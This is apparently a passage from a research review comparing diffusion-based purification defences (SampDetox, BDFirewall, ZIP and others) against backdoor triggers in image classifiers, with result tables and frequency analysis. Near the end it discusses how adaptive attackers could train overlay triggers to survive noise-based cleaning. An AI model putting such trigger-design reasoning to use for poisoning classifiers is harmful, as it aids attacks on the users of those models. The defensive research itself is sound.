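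None of this depends on the form of the attack, but DiffPure's argument also includes a hypothesis that does. Nie and colleagues describe adversarial perturbations as "small local structures" and expect noise to smooth them away before it destroys the global structure that determines an image's label. They therefore look for an intermediate amount of noise that removes the perturbations but preserves the global structure. A faint overlay is weak but not local. A sinusoidal wave, for example, extends across the whole image, so noise that preserves global structure may preserve the wave as well.

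Nie and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the purified image can be from the clean one. With high probability, the distance is at most

‖εₐ‖ + √(e^{2γ} − 1) · C_δ + γ · C_s

where εₐ is the perturbation, γ grows with the amount of noise, C_δ depends on the image size and the chosen level of confidence, and C_s limits the size of the network's estimates. The full size of the perturbation is in the bound, and the other terms only add to it. For the blended example, ‖εₐ‖ is about 7.8. With the noise of SampDetox's step 20 and 95% confidence, the second term is about 3.4, so the limit is at least 11.2, which is more than the distance before any cleaning. An upper limit doesn't rule out a much better result, but this one can't show that purification removes any of the trigger.

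### Noise drowns fine detail first

An image can be written as a sum of waves. Low-frequency waves carry gradual changes, such as a sky that brightens towards the horizon, and high-frequency waves carry fine texture and sharp edges. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which is its position. Natural images have much stronger low frequencies than high ones.

Pei, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain*, analysed what the forward steps do to each frequency. They show that the variance of the change in amplitude is approximately

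(1 − ᾱₜ)/2 − (1 − ᾱₜ)²/(16 · |x₀| · ᾱₜ)

where |x₀| is the image's amplitude at that frequency. When the noise is light, the first term dominates, and it is the same at every frequency. The same disturbance matters much more where the image is weak. For the phase, Pei and colleagues express this through the signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = √ᾱₜ · |x₀| / (√(1 − ᾱₜ) · |ε|)

where |ε| is the amplitude of the noise. By their approximation, the variance of the phase error is 1/√(1 − 1/SNR²) − 1. At an SNR of 10 the typical error is about 4 degrees, and at an SNR of 2 it is about 23 degrees. The formula breaks down at an SNR of 1, where signal and noise are equally strong.

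The smooth wave and its shuffled version give the same KL, but they differ in how strong they are relative to the noise at each frequency. The noise has its energy spread evenly over all frequencies, while a smooth wave of strength 20 has all its energy at one. In one colour channel of a 32 × 32 image, the wave is about 60 times as strong as the noise at that frequency after 20 steps, and still about 12 times as strong after 120. Shuffling spreads the same energy over every frequency, so the shuffled version is on average only 2.7 times as strong as the noise after 20 steps and about half as strong after 120.

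The denoiser then has to decide how much of the input at each frequency to keep. The best linear denoiser, the Wiener filter, keeps the share

S / (S + N)

where S is the average power of the training images at that frequency and N is the power of the noise. Suppose training images have a typical strength of 100 grey levels at some low frequency and 5 at some high one. With the noise of step 20, the filter keeps 99.7% of the low frequency and 47% of the high one. With the noise of step 120, it keeps 94% and 4%. The formula contains no term for the trigger, so the filter keeps the same share of a trigger as of the picture around it. A smooth trigger passes through because pictures normally have a lot of content at low frequencies.

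Unlike a Wiener filter, a diffusion model can preserve a sharp edge while smoothing the flat area beside it, and it replaces lost texture with plausible new texture. The strengths in the example are only illustrative. In a heavily textured picture, noise of 5 levels would leave much of the fine detail intact. Still, the filter shows how a network that was never trained on triggers could remove one trigger and preserve another.

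In *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain*, Rao, Wang and Liu (2024) compared the frequencies that triggers disturb in two visible attacks, BadNets and the input-aware attack, and two invisible ones, WaNet and ISSBA. The visible triggers disturbed low frequencies more. They then trained networks on images that contained only the low-frequency or only the high-frequency part of a trigger's change. Either part was enough to plant a BadNets backdoor, but the low-frequency part failed for WaNet, which depended on middle and high frequencies, where light noise does the most damage relative to the image.

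In another experiment, Rao and colleagues used fixed random noise as the trigger and varied its strength. A strength of 0.06 in the high frequencies gave a high ASR, while even 0.8 in the low frequencies gave a lower one. An attacker who wants a smooth trigger therefore has to make it strong, which also makes it harder to mask with noise. However, these results concern what networks learn, and Rao and colleagues did not track how a global pass affects each part of a trigger.

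Tests on images whose classes depend on fine detail give indirect evidence that noising and denoising damages texture more than shape. When Yang and colleagues tested SampDetox on a dataset of textures, CA fell by 8.0 percentage points for the model with the BadNets backdoor and by 6.4 for the one with WaNet, compared with 2.4 and 2.1 points on CIFAR-10. However, these figures include the second stage of the defence, and the datasets differ in other ways. An even shift in colour is at the opposite extreme from fine texture, because it is the smoothest change possible. Nie and colleagues acknowledge that DiffPure cannot defend against colour-related corruptions, which they attribute to diffusion models' sensitivity to colour.

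### When purifiers protect low frequencies

Recent purification methods deliberately use this pattern. Pei and colleagues compared clean images with adversarial ones and found that the damage to both amplitude and phase grows with frequency. They concluded that ordinary diffusion purification harms the low frequencies for little benefit, and designed FreqPure to protect them. At each reverse step, FreqPure estimates the clean image and replaces the estimate's low-frequency amplitudes with the input's. It keeps the low-frequency phases within a set range of the input's instead of replacing them, because adversarial perturbations affect phase at every frequency.

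*MANI-Pure* (2025) combines FreqPure with a different way of adding noise. It divides the input's frequencies into bands, computes the average magnitude of each band and uses these averages to decide how much noise goes where.

Both methods target adversarial perturbations, and their reasoning is sensible for that purpose. But the replacement step looks counterproductive against a semi-visible backdoor trigger. The input's low-frequency amplitudes include the overlay's, so FreqPure would restore the overlay's amplitudes at every reverse step, even if the denoiser had started to remove them. A purifier that is better against one kind of attack may therefore not be better against the other.

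### Cases that frequency alone does not explain

The BadNets checkerboard survived a global pass almost completely in Li and colleagues' tests, even though it is about as fine a pattern as an image can hold. Its squares are fully black and white, and noise of 5 levels can't hide a jump of 255. Whether a trigger survives depends on its strength relative to the noise at the frequencies it uses, so a strong trigger can survive at any frequency.

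Yang and colleagues found that the global pass alone reduced the ASR of LF, the smooth optimised pattern, to about 3%, although LF should survive if frequency were the only factor. The pattern may be too weak to survive. Its very low visibility score isn't enough to show this, because SSIM is barely sensitive to smooth changes.

Another possibility is that the network learned only part of the pattern. Rao and colleagues' experiment with random noise suggests that networks pick up high-frequency triggers at much lower strengths. A model trained on blended images might therefore respond mainly to the outlines of the Hello Kitty picture and hardly at all to its broad areas of colour. If the global pass blurred the outlines, the backdoor would stop working even though most of the overlay was still in the image. A model that had learned the broad areas would still respond.

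This could help explain why the two main papers agree that the sinusoidal wave survives but disagree about Blended. The blended picture has many finer parts, and networks from two training runs might learn different ones, whereas the wave has no finer part to learn. Researchers could test this conjecture by splitting the blended pattern into coarse and fine parts, as Rao and colleagues did with other triggers, and running the global pass on each.

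### What the denoiser accepts as part of the picture

Yang and colleagues assume that the diffusion model's training data contain no information about backdoor triggers. They conclude from this that denoising restores the original image without the trigger. Their second theorem, about locating triggers, relies on the same assumption. *How Do Diffusion Models Improve* (2025) describes a common intuition about purification that supports their argument. The intuition is that the model projects a disturbed image back towards the set of natural images, so the result should depend on how well the model represents that set.

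A denoising network can fail to remove a trigger even if it has never seen that trigger before, because it has learned to remove Gaussian noise and the trigger is not part of that noise. *ADBM* (2024) similarly objects that DiffPure relies on models built to generate images rather than to purify attacked ones, even though attacked images have a different distribution from clean ones.

An exact denoiser would score a candidate image by how plausible it is as a natural picture and how well it fits the noisy input. When the input comes from the triggered image, that image fits better than the clean one, and the average log of its advantage is exactly the KL divergence. To favor the clean original at step 20, the denoiser would have to assign it a prior probability about e^17,000 times that of the blended version. Spread over 3,072 values, that is about 8 bits per value, roughly the difference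 between an image that is certain and one picked at random from all possible images. A photograph with a faint cat drawn over it is unusual, but far less so than this, so an exact denoiser would still favor the blended version.

At step 120, the required advantage is only about 0.35 bits per value, which a good model of natural images might well provide. At step 20, the denoiser can also remove the weakest parts of a pattern without removing the rest, since each part contributes its own share of the KL. So an exact denoiser should keep most of a blended overlay after light noise, whether or not it has seen one before, and its training data should matter more as the noise gets heavier. Real denoisers are approximate, and nobody has shown how closely they match this calculation for faint overlays.

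Yang and colleagues' experiments fit the idea that a denoiser's training data matter little for the faint triggers. They compared a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 with one trained on ImageNet and with an ImageNet model fine-tuned on a few CIFAR-10 images. The ASR for Blended was 1.96%, 1.54% and 1.64%, respectively, and for SIG it was close to 11% with all three. PA for SIG dropped from 65.06% to 56.04% with the ImageNet model, so training data affected the restored picture more than the trigger. All three models learned from ordinary photographs, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen with a denoiser whose training images often contained reflections or double exposures.

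Yang and colleagues expect SampDetox to work less well when a trigger resembles the images the denoiser was trained on. Their example is the CBA attack, whose trigger is two natural images joined together. SampDetox reduced its ASR from 90.17% to 37.28% and raised PA to only 38.45%. Each half is ordinary image content, so the denoiser is unlikely to change either. Visible physical objects used as triggers should be hard to remove for the same reason.

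ReFool's reflections are closer to a semi-visible overlay. SampDetox reduced the attack's ASR to 1.72% on CIFAR-10 and 4.10% on Tiny-ImageNet, even though a diffusion model's training data may have included reflections. Yang and colleagues argue that the semantic features ReFool uses lie outside the denoiser's training distribution. Their second explanation is that the backdoor might fail even if the denoiser partly restored the reflection, because the model's prediction on triggered images changed at an average noise share of only 0.076.

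ASR cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it falls both when the overlay disappears and when the model stops responding to it. To measure the residue directly, one could run the global pass on a clean image and its triggered copy with the same random noise, then subtract one result from the other. Any pattern left in the difference would be residue, and its strength at each frequency would show what the denoiser kept.

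## Ablation experiments: the global pass run alone

An ablation experiment switches off part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Yang et al. and Li et al. each ran one that left only a 20-step global pass on. In both papers, the pass defeated WaNet and BPP but failed against SIG. For Blended, ASR after the pass was 1.86% in one paper and 53.14% in the other.

### How SampDetox's first stage works

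The first of SampDetox's two stages is a global pass. It adds noise to the input with the forward formula at t = 20, which takes one calculation because the formula gives the noisy image at any step directly. The reverse step then runs 20 times, from t = 20 down to t = 1.

The procedure doesn't use the classifier's predictions, so the cleaned image doesn't depend on which model will receive it. Each run uses different random noise, so two runs on the same image give slightly different results, and an image that barely triggers the backdoor after one run may not trigger it after the next.

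Yang and colleagues leave visible triggers to the second stage, which compares the cleaned image with the input and adds heavier noise where they differ. Under their design, SIG should therefore survive the first stage. Blended and LF are a stricter test because Yang and colleagues put both in the group that the first stage should handle.

### SampDetox with its second stage switched off

With only the first stage running, three of the ten attacks on CIFAR-10 still succeeded more than a third of the time. SIG had an ASR of 92.33%, compared with 98.50% without any defence, TrojanNN had 46.86% and LC had 34.75%. PA for SIG was 9.48%, slightly lower than with no defence, so the pass restored the correct classification for practically none of those images. The other seven attacks had ASRs below 7%, including Blended at 1.86%, LF at 3.02% and WaNet at 5.60%. BadNets (6.61%) and Dynamic (3.82%)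 were also among the seven, although Yang and colleagues class them as visible.

The three attacks that survived have the highest visibility scores, all above 0.12, and every attack with a score below 0.1 ended with an ASR under 7%. In this experiment, SSIM predicted the outcome better than the labels "visible" and "invisible" did. The paper's comment that less visible triggers leave a higher ASR is the opposite of what its table shows.

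The 1.86% ASR for Blended may not include any backdoor effect. PA was 86.65%, so the model got about 13% of the images wrong. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 1.5% of the images would get the target label by chance. The same estimate gives 1.2% for WaNet and 1.7% for BPP, but their actual ASRs were 5.60% and 6.15%, so a few of those images probably still set off the backdoor.

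Switching the second stage back on reduced SIG to 11.03%, TrojanNN to 1.86% and LC to 1.55%. It did not help against Blended, which went from 1.86% to 1.96% with the same PA, so the global pass alone stopped Blended in these tests.

Yang and colleagues report no error bars, but the table gives some idea of how much results vary between runs. With the second stage on, CA rose from 88.65% to 90.23% for the model with the Blended backdoor and from 89.09% to 90.59% for the model with BPP. There is no obvious reason why extra noise would make clean images easier to classify, so differences of a point or two are probably due to chance.

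### From 5 to 40 noise steps

Yang and colleagues also varied the number of steps in the global pass, again with the second stage off. They report only averages over the five attacks they call invisible (Blended, LF, WaNet, ISSBA and BPP).

| Steps | CA | PA | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.07% | 62.48% | 27.58% |
| 10 | 91.22% | 78.69% | 12.96% |
| 15 | 90.92% | 86.35% | 5.39% |
| 20 | 90.65% | 86.43% | 1.73% |
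| 25 | 88.26% | 85.13% | 1.80% |
| 30 | 86.77% | 84.56% | 1.71% |
| 35 | 84.91% | 83.78% | 1.75% |
| 40 | 82.30% | 83.01% | 1.72% |

In the noise schedule tested, the standard deviation is about 2 grey levels at step 5 and 9 at step 40. ASR falls quickly up to 20 steps, then stays close to the level that ordinary misclassification would produce. For these five attacks, 20 steps is a sensible choice because further steps only reduce accuracy, including a loss of 8 points of CA by step 40.

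The averages don't show how the attacks differ, especially when the global pass is light. At 5 steps, the five ASRs add up to about 138%, so all five attacks could have been near 28%, or one could have been at 98% and the others at 10%. Blended may have been almost intact at that point. At 20 steps, the five ASRs add up to only 8.65%, so no single attack can have been above that. Blended therefore cannot have had an ASR of 53% at 20 steps in Yang and colleagues' tests.

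The curve does not quite match the stage ablation, though. For the same five attacks at the same 20 steps, the ablation has an average ASR of 3.65%, about twice the 1.73% in the table above, and an average CA of 89.50% instead of 90.65%. WaNet and BPP alone would contribute 2.35 points to the average ASR. The two experiments may come from separate runs.

This curve does not include SIG. For the visible attacks, Yang and colleagues kept the global pass at 20 steps and varied only the second stage, so their results don't show how much global noise it would take to stop SIG's wave, which covers the whole image, or how much of the picture would remain at that noise level.

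### The same pass inside BDFirewall

The last of BDFirewall's three stages is a 20-step global pass modelled on SampDetox's. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used the diffusion model that Yang and colleagues published. With the other two stages switched off, their experiment should be nearly the same as the one above. They tested the pass alone on seven attacks. Each ASR cell in the table gives the value without a defence, then the value after the pass.

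| Attack | ASR, Yang and colleagues | PA after pass | ASR, Li and colleagues | PA after pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97% → 6.61% | 88.15% | 95.03% → 95.03% | 4.95% |
| Dynamic (input-aware) | 98.19% → 3.82% | 85.62% | 98.25% → 93.16% | 6.18% |
| TrojanNN | 99.03% → 46.86% | 35.51% | 100.00% → 99.95% | 0.04% |
| SIG | 98.50% → 92.33% | 9.48% | 99.27% → 98.88% | 1.00% |
| Blended | 99.51% → 1.86% | 86.65% | 99.92% → 53.14% | 39.35% |
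| WaNet | 91.05% → 5.60% | 88.91% | 89.71% → 1.35% | 84.54% |
| BPP | 98.40% → 6.15% | 84.84% | 99.77% → 1.02% | 83.01% |

Li and colleagues conclude from the Blended and SIG rows of this experiment that the global pass cannot completely remove a semi-visible trigger and that the remainder can still activate the backdoor. They also show images cleaned by the complete SampDetox and point to traces of the triggers in them.

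Each paper's results fit how it classifies triggers. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the triggers with high SSIM-based scores survived. In Li and colleagues' tests, the three triggers that replace pixels survived almost intact, the two overlays survived wholly or partly, and the two nearly invisible changes did not survive.

An ASR of 53.14% means that in about half of the images, enough of the overlay remained to trigger the backdoor. It doesn't measure how much of the overlay remained. Of the images that no longer got the target label, 84% got their true label, compared with 86% for WaNet. PA is low because the backdoor still works so often, and the pass itself did little damage to the images.

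The figure was also stable in Li and colleagues' own tests. When they switched on the patch-removal stage, which has little to remove from a blended image, ASR was 52.70%.

Another combination suggests that a global pass of fixed strength can have almost no effect on a strong overlay but nearly suffice against a weaker one. BDFirewall has a stage that estimates an overlay and subtracts it. That stage alone left Blended at 26.14% and SIG at 14.94%, and adding the global pass after it reduced them to 4.03% and 2.71%. The pass had almost no effect on SIG at full strength, but it removed most of the effect that remained after subtraction. The comparison is rough because what remains after subtraction isn't necessarily a fainter copy of the same wave.

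Li and colleagues' ablation table probably contains a copying error. It lists SIG without a defence at a PA of 0.71% and an ASR of 99.27%, but their main table gives those values for LF and lists SIG at 0.08% and 99.91%. The rest of the column seems to be about SIG, since its values for the complete defence match SIG's in the main table. The error makes little difference, because SIG's ASR without a defence is above 99% in both tables and was 98.88% after the global pass alone.

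Yang and colleagues never ran their second stage alone, because it needs the output of the first, so their table shows whether the global pass is sufficient but gives little evidence about whether it is necessary. Li and colleagues ran every combination. Removing the global pass from the complete BDFirewall raised ASR from 2.77% to 86.23% for WaNet and from 1.27% to 99.01% for BPP, so nothing else in their defence can replace it for those triggers. Neither ablation directly measured the trigger features that the pass leaves behind.

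### What other researchers found when they ran SampDetox

Li and colleagues also ran the complete SampDetox with its default 20 and 120 steps. For Blended on CIFAR-10, it left an ASR of 54.34% and a PA of 38.10%, compared with 1.96% and 86.65% in the original paper. In both papers, the complete defence did about as well against Blended as the global pass alone. The difference between the two papers' results therefore comes from the global pass, or from the triggered images and models used to test it.

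In *Lite-BD*, Miah and Bi (2026) ran SampDetox as a comparison for their own defence, which shrinks images and then enlarges them. The table gives the ASR that each paper reports on CIFAR-10 after applying the complete SampDetox.

| Attack | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Miah and Bi |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 2.11% | 14.12% | 98.8% |
| LC | 1.55% | 86.50% | 93.8% |
| TrojanNN | 1.86% | 72.95% | 5.4% |
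| Dynamic (input-aware) | 1.45% | 49.49% | Not tested |
| SIG | 11.03% | 95.31% | 30.7% |
| Blended | 1.96% | 54.34% | 6.3% |
| LF | 3.02% | 44.16% | 40.0% |
| WaNet | 5.59% | 2.47% | 5.4% |
| ISSBA | 1.60% | 0.92% | Not tested |
| BPP | 6.15% | 1.76% | 4.4% |

All three papers report low results for the nearly invisible triggers, but their results differ widely for most of the others. The results in the BadNets row are not directly comparable because Miah and Bi used a 6 × 6 patch, which has four times the area of the patch in the other two papers. Miah and Bi suggest that the diffusion model may reconstruct a patch of that size.

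On Blended, Miah and Bi's result is much closer to the original paper's. So is that of Yu and colleagues, whose CIFAR-10 test of SampDetox left Blended at 0.72%. That makes three low results and one high one on CIFAR-10. But SampDetox did much more damage to clean images in Miah and Bi's test, where it cut the Blended model's CA from 94.6% to 77.2%, while Yang and colleagues lost fewer than 4 points. A pass that damages images as much as Miah and Bi's did may also remove more of an overlay, so their 6.3% is weaker support for the original result than it looks.

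In two independent reruns, LF still had an ASR of 40% or more after cleaning, compared with 3.02% in the original paper. Much more of SIG also survived in both reruns than in the original. So the broader claim that overlays can survive this kind of cleaning doesn't depend on Blended.

Miah and Bi got similar results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, where SampDetox left an ASR of 5.5% for Blended, 27.8% for SIG and 35.8% for LF. On GTSRB, it left 23.7% for Blended and 62.2% for SIG, whose ASR was only 68.0% before cleaning. Some of the Blended figure may come from how they count images. For WaNet and BPP on GTSRB, PA and ASR add up to about 102% and 103%, so some images must count towards both, presumably signs whose true class is the target class.

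Larger photographs seem harder to clean. On Imagenette, Li and colleagues found that SampDetox left Blended at about 66%, and Yu and colleagues found 97.71%. A plausible reason is that a 160 × 160 image has 25 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 image. If the pattern grows with the image and the noise per pixel stays the same, the noise averages out over more pixels and masks a smooth pattern about five times less well. Yang and colleagues did not test Blended on images of this size.

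In the paper's own tests on other datasets, SampDetox also left a small residue, with Blended at 4.34% on GTSRB and 5.31% on Tiny-ImageNet. Those datasets have 43 and 200 classes, so accidental errors, if evenly spread, would put only about 0.2% of images in the target class. The backdoor probably causes most of the remaining 4% to 5%.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) argue in *Beyond Small Patches* that existing defences such as SampDetox may transform broad parts of an image without checking which regions drive the prediction. This criticism is fair for patch triggers but applies less well to an overlay, which leaves no untouched region to compare with.

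### Possible causes of the disagreement over Blended

Random variation in the test images can't explain a 50-point gap. CIFAR-10 has 9,000 test images outside the target class. If both teams used all of them, the sampling error on an ASR of 53% is about 1 point either way.

Differences in how PA is calculated can't explain it either. Yang and colleagues seem to include images that truly belong to the target class, while Li and colleagues exclude them. Including those images would raise Li and colleagues' PA from 39.35% to roughly 45%, still far below 86.65%, and would not change ASR.

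A single unusually good or bad model is also unlikely to explain the difference between the two teams' results. Yang and colleagues tested the complete SampDetox against Blended on nine backdoored models, covering three classifier designs on each of three datasets, and ASR ranged from 1.57% to 6.55%. Li and colleagues found about 62% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, which is similar to their 54% on CIFAR-10 and 66% on Imagenette. Each team's results are consistent across its tests, so the cause is probably something those tests share.

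A lower blend ratio, and so a fainter overlay, in Yang and colleagues' tests would be the simplest explanation, and the results after subtraction suggest that overlay strength can matter this much. Li and colleagues used a ratio of 0.2. Yang and colleagues state in their appendix that the attack has a blending coefficient, but they give no value and refer to BackdoorBench for the settings. Li and colleagues also took attacks from BackdoorBench, as well as from another toolbox, so the ratios may well have been the same. Yang and colleagues' average visibility score for Blended, 0.067, is at least seven times that of any other attack they call invisible, so their overlay can't have been extremely faint, but the score doesn't determine the ratio.

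The two papers' results also differ for BadNets. Both teams used a 3 × 3 checkerboard, but the global pass left an ASR of 6.61% in one paper and 95.03% in the other, a larger gap than for Blended. The checkerboard has no blend ratio, so something else must differ between the experiments, and it may affect Blended as well.

The SIG results suggest the same thing. Yang and colleagues used a wave with a frequency of 3, and the complete SampDetox left 11.03%. Li and colleagues used a wave with the same frequency and a strength of 40, and SampDetox left 95.67%. Yang and colleagues don't give the strength of their wave, so it may have been different.

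The amount of noise depends on the noise schedule as well as the number of steps. At step 20 of 1,000, the cosine schedule that Yang and colleagues used gives noise of about 5 grey levels, while the linear schedule common in earlier diffusion models gives about 10. Li and colleagues say they used the published CIFAR-10 model and the default settings, so their schedule should match Yang and colleagues'. In Yang and colleagues' tests, replacing the diffusion model hardly changed the ASR for Blended, although a model trained on ImageNet lowered PA, especially for visible triggers.

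However, the two passes seem to have worked differently. Both teams tried DDIM, which runs a diffusion model faster by skipping steps. Yang and colleagues used it to speed up sampling 20 times, which should reduce the first stage's 20 reverse steps to one. PA for WaNet hardly changed, going from 88.92% to 88.82%. When Li and colleagues reduced their pass to a single DDIM step, PA for WaNet fell from 84.44% to 46.97%. With no denoising at all it was 45.94%, which is surprisingly low if the noise was only 5 grey levels.

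Li and colleagues' noise may therefore have been heavier than they intended, or their single step may not have matched the noise level. Heavier noise would help explain why WaNet and BPP did worse in their tests than in Yang and colleagues'. But it should also have destroyed more of the blended pattern, which makes the 53.14% harder to explain.

Denoising can affect ASR as well as picture quality. Li and colleagues found that, with the complete BDFirewall, Blended's ASR was 4.01% with 20 denoising steps, 8.12% with five DDIM steps, 18.05% with one and 28.97% with none. A badly matched denoiser might therefore let more attacks succeed even when the noise is strong. This is a conjecture, because the same mismatch would also have to leave the ASR of WaNet and BPP at 1% in the 20-step test.

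Yang and colleagues found something similar when they tested, as a comparison for SampDetox, a defence that only adds a large amount of noise. It reduced CA for the Blended model from 93.85% to 71.14% but still left an ASR of 25.78%. The blended trigger in their tests could therefore survive noise that seriously damaged the picture. This makes it rather surprising that a light global pass removed the trigger almost completely. The denoising must have contributed, unless the noise in that comparison was lighter than it sounds.

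A backdoored classifier that needs an almost perfect trigger will stop responding after light cleaning, while one that tolerates changes may still respond to what remains of the trigger. This could explain the BadNets result. Noise of 5 grey levels barely changes black and white squares, so if the pass left the checkerboard mostly intact, Yang and colleagues' model must have been very sensitive to small changes in it. Their robustness test supports this. In their example images, a noise share of 0.075 was enough to change the prediction for BadNets, almost the same as the 0.072 for WaNet.

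The two papers' models differ in other ways. Before any defence, the SIG model's CA was 84.94% in Yang and colleagues' paper and 90.13% in Li and colleagues', and the BadNets model's ASR was 99.97% in one and 95.03% in the other. Li and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training data for these attacks. Yang and colleagues rely on BackdoorBench's settings for such details. A difference in the training procedure could affect all nine of their Blended models in the same way.

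That seems the best single explanation, because it could account for both BadNets and Blended without requiring Li and colleagues' pass to be weak against one trigger and strong against another. It is far from established. The two Blended models look very similar before cleaning, with CAs of 93.85% and 93.47% and ASRs above 99%. There may also be more than one cause, such as a small difference in blend ratio as well as a difference in training.

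### Attackers who prepare for the noise

An attacker has some control over how tolerant the model is. Yang and colleagues tested this with two adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacks add noise to the training samples, one for WaNet and the other for BadNets. SampDetox kept ASR below 6% for both at every noise level they tried.

These tests provide little evidence about semi-visible triggers. A warp is mostly fine detail, and too much training noise prevented the model from learning it at all. The second stage handles BadNets, which Yang and colleagues tested only against the complete defence. An overlay trained under noise would be a more serious challenge, because the noise hides its fine parts but leaves its smooth parts recognisable, so training would favour reliance on the smooth parts. An attacker could also run a global pass on some of the poisoned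 training images and keep their target label. The network would then learn from the same trigger features that the defence leaves behind. Yang and colleagues tested neither attack.

### An exchange of models and cleaning code

The most direct way to settle the disagreement would be to take one Blended model from each team and run both teams' global passes on triggered images for each model, which gives four ASRs. If the ASR is high whenever the model comes from Li and colleagues, the cause is in the model or its trigger. If it is high whenever their pass is used, the cause is in the cleaning code. Yang and colleagues have published their code, and Li and colleagues promised to release theirs once their paper was accepted.

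The experiment would also have to swap the two triggers between the models' training sets, since each model normally comes with its own trigger. Training several models at blend ratios of, say, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 would show how steeply ASR depends on the ratio and how much it varies between training runs. Measuring the noise in grey levels just before denoising would immediately reveal any difference in schedule. The same experiment should include the BadNets checkerboard, because it has no blend ratio and the two teams disagree about it even more.

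## Comparative tests: blurring, resizing and guided restoration

A global pass uses noise to treat the whole image, so it could fail against the sinusoidal wave either because it treats the whole image or because it uses noise. Other defences also change the whole image, but they blur it, resize it or rebuild it from a degraded copy, so their results help to separate the two explanations. Some of them stop the wave where noise fails, but they often reduce accuracy more, and research teams report widely different results for the same method.

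### Noise, shrinking and blurring

Yang and colleagues compared three simple transformations on CIFAR-10. Noising only adds heavy noise, ShrinkPad shrinks the image and places it at random within padding, and Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. None of them restores lost detail. The table compares their results with SampDetox's on the three semi-visible triggers.

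| Transformation | SIG: ASR | SIG: CA | Blended: ASR | Blended: CA | LF: ASR | LF: CA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.50% | 84.94% | 99.51% | 93.85% | 99.48% | 93.63% |
| Noising | 91.34% | 60.43% | 25.78% | 71.14% | 4.31% | 73.43% |
| ShrinkPad | 8.35% | 64.19% | 2.54% | 72.93% | 5.33% | 73.67% |
| Blur | 6.69% | 55.74% | 7.69% | 68.61% | 2.37% | 66.33% |
| SampDetox | 11.03% | 83.71% | 1.96% | 90.23% | 3.02% | 90.01% |

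All three simple transformations lowered the SIG model's CA by 21 to 29 points, but only noising left the backdoor working. The amount of damage to the image therefore doesn't explain why the wave trigger stopped working under the other two. Those two also treated the whole image, so noising's failure in this test seems to come from the noise itself.

Blurring may have disabled the wave almost completely. PA was 48.50%. If the errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, ASR would be nearly 6% by chance, close to the measured 6.69%. SampDetox had a higher ASR, but its PA was also higher, at 65.06%, because it preserved more of the picture.

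Most images users submit probably carry no trigger, so the loss of CA matters a lot. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 images carry the wave. Going by these results, shrinking and padding all 1,000 would correct about 5 of the 10 but cause about 205 new errors among the other 990. SampDetox would correct about as many and cause about 12 new errors.

The loss is worse when classes depend on fine detail. On the texture dataset, the BadNets model's CA fell from 65.42% to 33.17% with blurring, 41.27% with ShrinkPad and 57.46% with SampDetox. Yang and colleagues did not test an overlay on those images.

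### Moving the stripes

Noise does not move the wave's stripes, so a network can still find them by combining many pixels. For example, averaging down a column of 32 pixels reduces independent noise by a factor of √32, or about 5.7, without weakening the stripe.

Shrinking and padding the image moves SIG's stripes. In these tests, SIG's three waves are each about 10.7 columns long. If ShrinkPad reduced the image to 28 columns (an assumed figure), each wave would be about 9.3 columns long, and some stripes would move by as many as 4 columns. That is more than a third of a wavelength, so a bright stripe could largely cover a place where there was a dark one during training.

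Results from Miah and Bi support this explanation. In their CIFAR-10 tests, ShrinkPad reduced SIG's ASR from 99.9% to 0.1%. Shrinking the image and then enlarging it to full size, which returns each stripe to its original position, left an ASR of 95.3%. But image classifiers tolerate some movement, and the padding adds a blank border, so the position of the stripes may be only part of the reason.

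Why blurring worked is less clear. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1 pixel would weaken a wave of this length by only 16%, and one of 2 pixels would halve it. Yang and colleagues don't say how strong their blur was, but a CA of 55.74% suggests it was heavy. The wave may have become too faint to trigger the backdoor, or the loss of fine detail may have changed how the network responded to it.

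### Blurring followed by guided restoration

ZIP, short for zero-shot image purification, dates from 2023 and tries to recover the detail that blurring destroys. The defender first blurs the input x′ to get a guide image, y = Ax′, where A stands for the blur. ZIP can also use other linear transformations, such as removing colour. A diffusion model then builds a new image from noise. At each reverse step it produces an estimate x̂ of the finished image, and ZIP corrects the estimate so that it agrees with the guide. In simplified form, the correction is

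x̂ + A⁺(y − Ax̂)

where A⁺ reverses the blur as far as possible. The term in brackets is the difference between the guide and a blurred copy of the estimate. If the estimate is too dark in some area, for example, the correction brightens that area. The input therefore determines the broad shapes and colours, and the diffusion model supplies the fine detail.

Blurring removes some triggers from the guide, and these should not return unless the diffusion model generates them by chance. Any trigger left in the guide influences the new image at every step. If the blur averages 4 × 4 pixel blocks, a fine checkerboard becomes plain grey, but SIG's wave keeps about 78% of its strength. FreqPure probably has the same weakness when it restores the input's low frequencies.

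Yang and colleagues' results fit this reasoning. On CIFAR-10, ZIP left SIG with an ASR of 36.58% and no other attack above 9%. For the SIG model, ZIP gave a much higher CA than plain blurring (82.15% against 55.74%) but a lower PA (35.60% against 48.50%). Restoration seems to have improved the clean images but also brought back part of the wave in the triggered ones. The comparison is imperfect because the two methods may have used blurs of different strengths.

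Restoration worked much better against LF than against Blended. For LF, PA was 60.98% with plain blurring and 86.59% with ZIP, and ASR was only 5.85%. For Blended, PA hardly changed, going from 61.76% to 63.81%, although CA rose by 20 points.

### ZIP in the hands of three teams

Two other teams have run ZIP on CIFAR-10 to compare it with their own defences. The table gives the ASR that remained in each test.

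| Attack | Yang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Miah and Bi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended | 8.72% | 29.30% | 6.4% |
| SIG | 36.58% | 92.70% | 92.0% |
| LF | 5.85% | 77.91% | 74.8% |
| WaNet | 8.36% | 32.20% | 5.4% |
| BPP | 7.20% | 3.39% | 4.7% |

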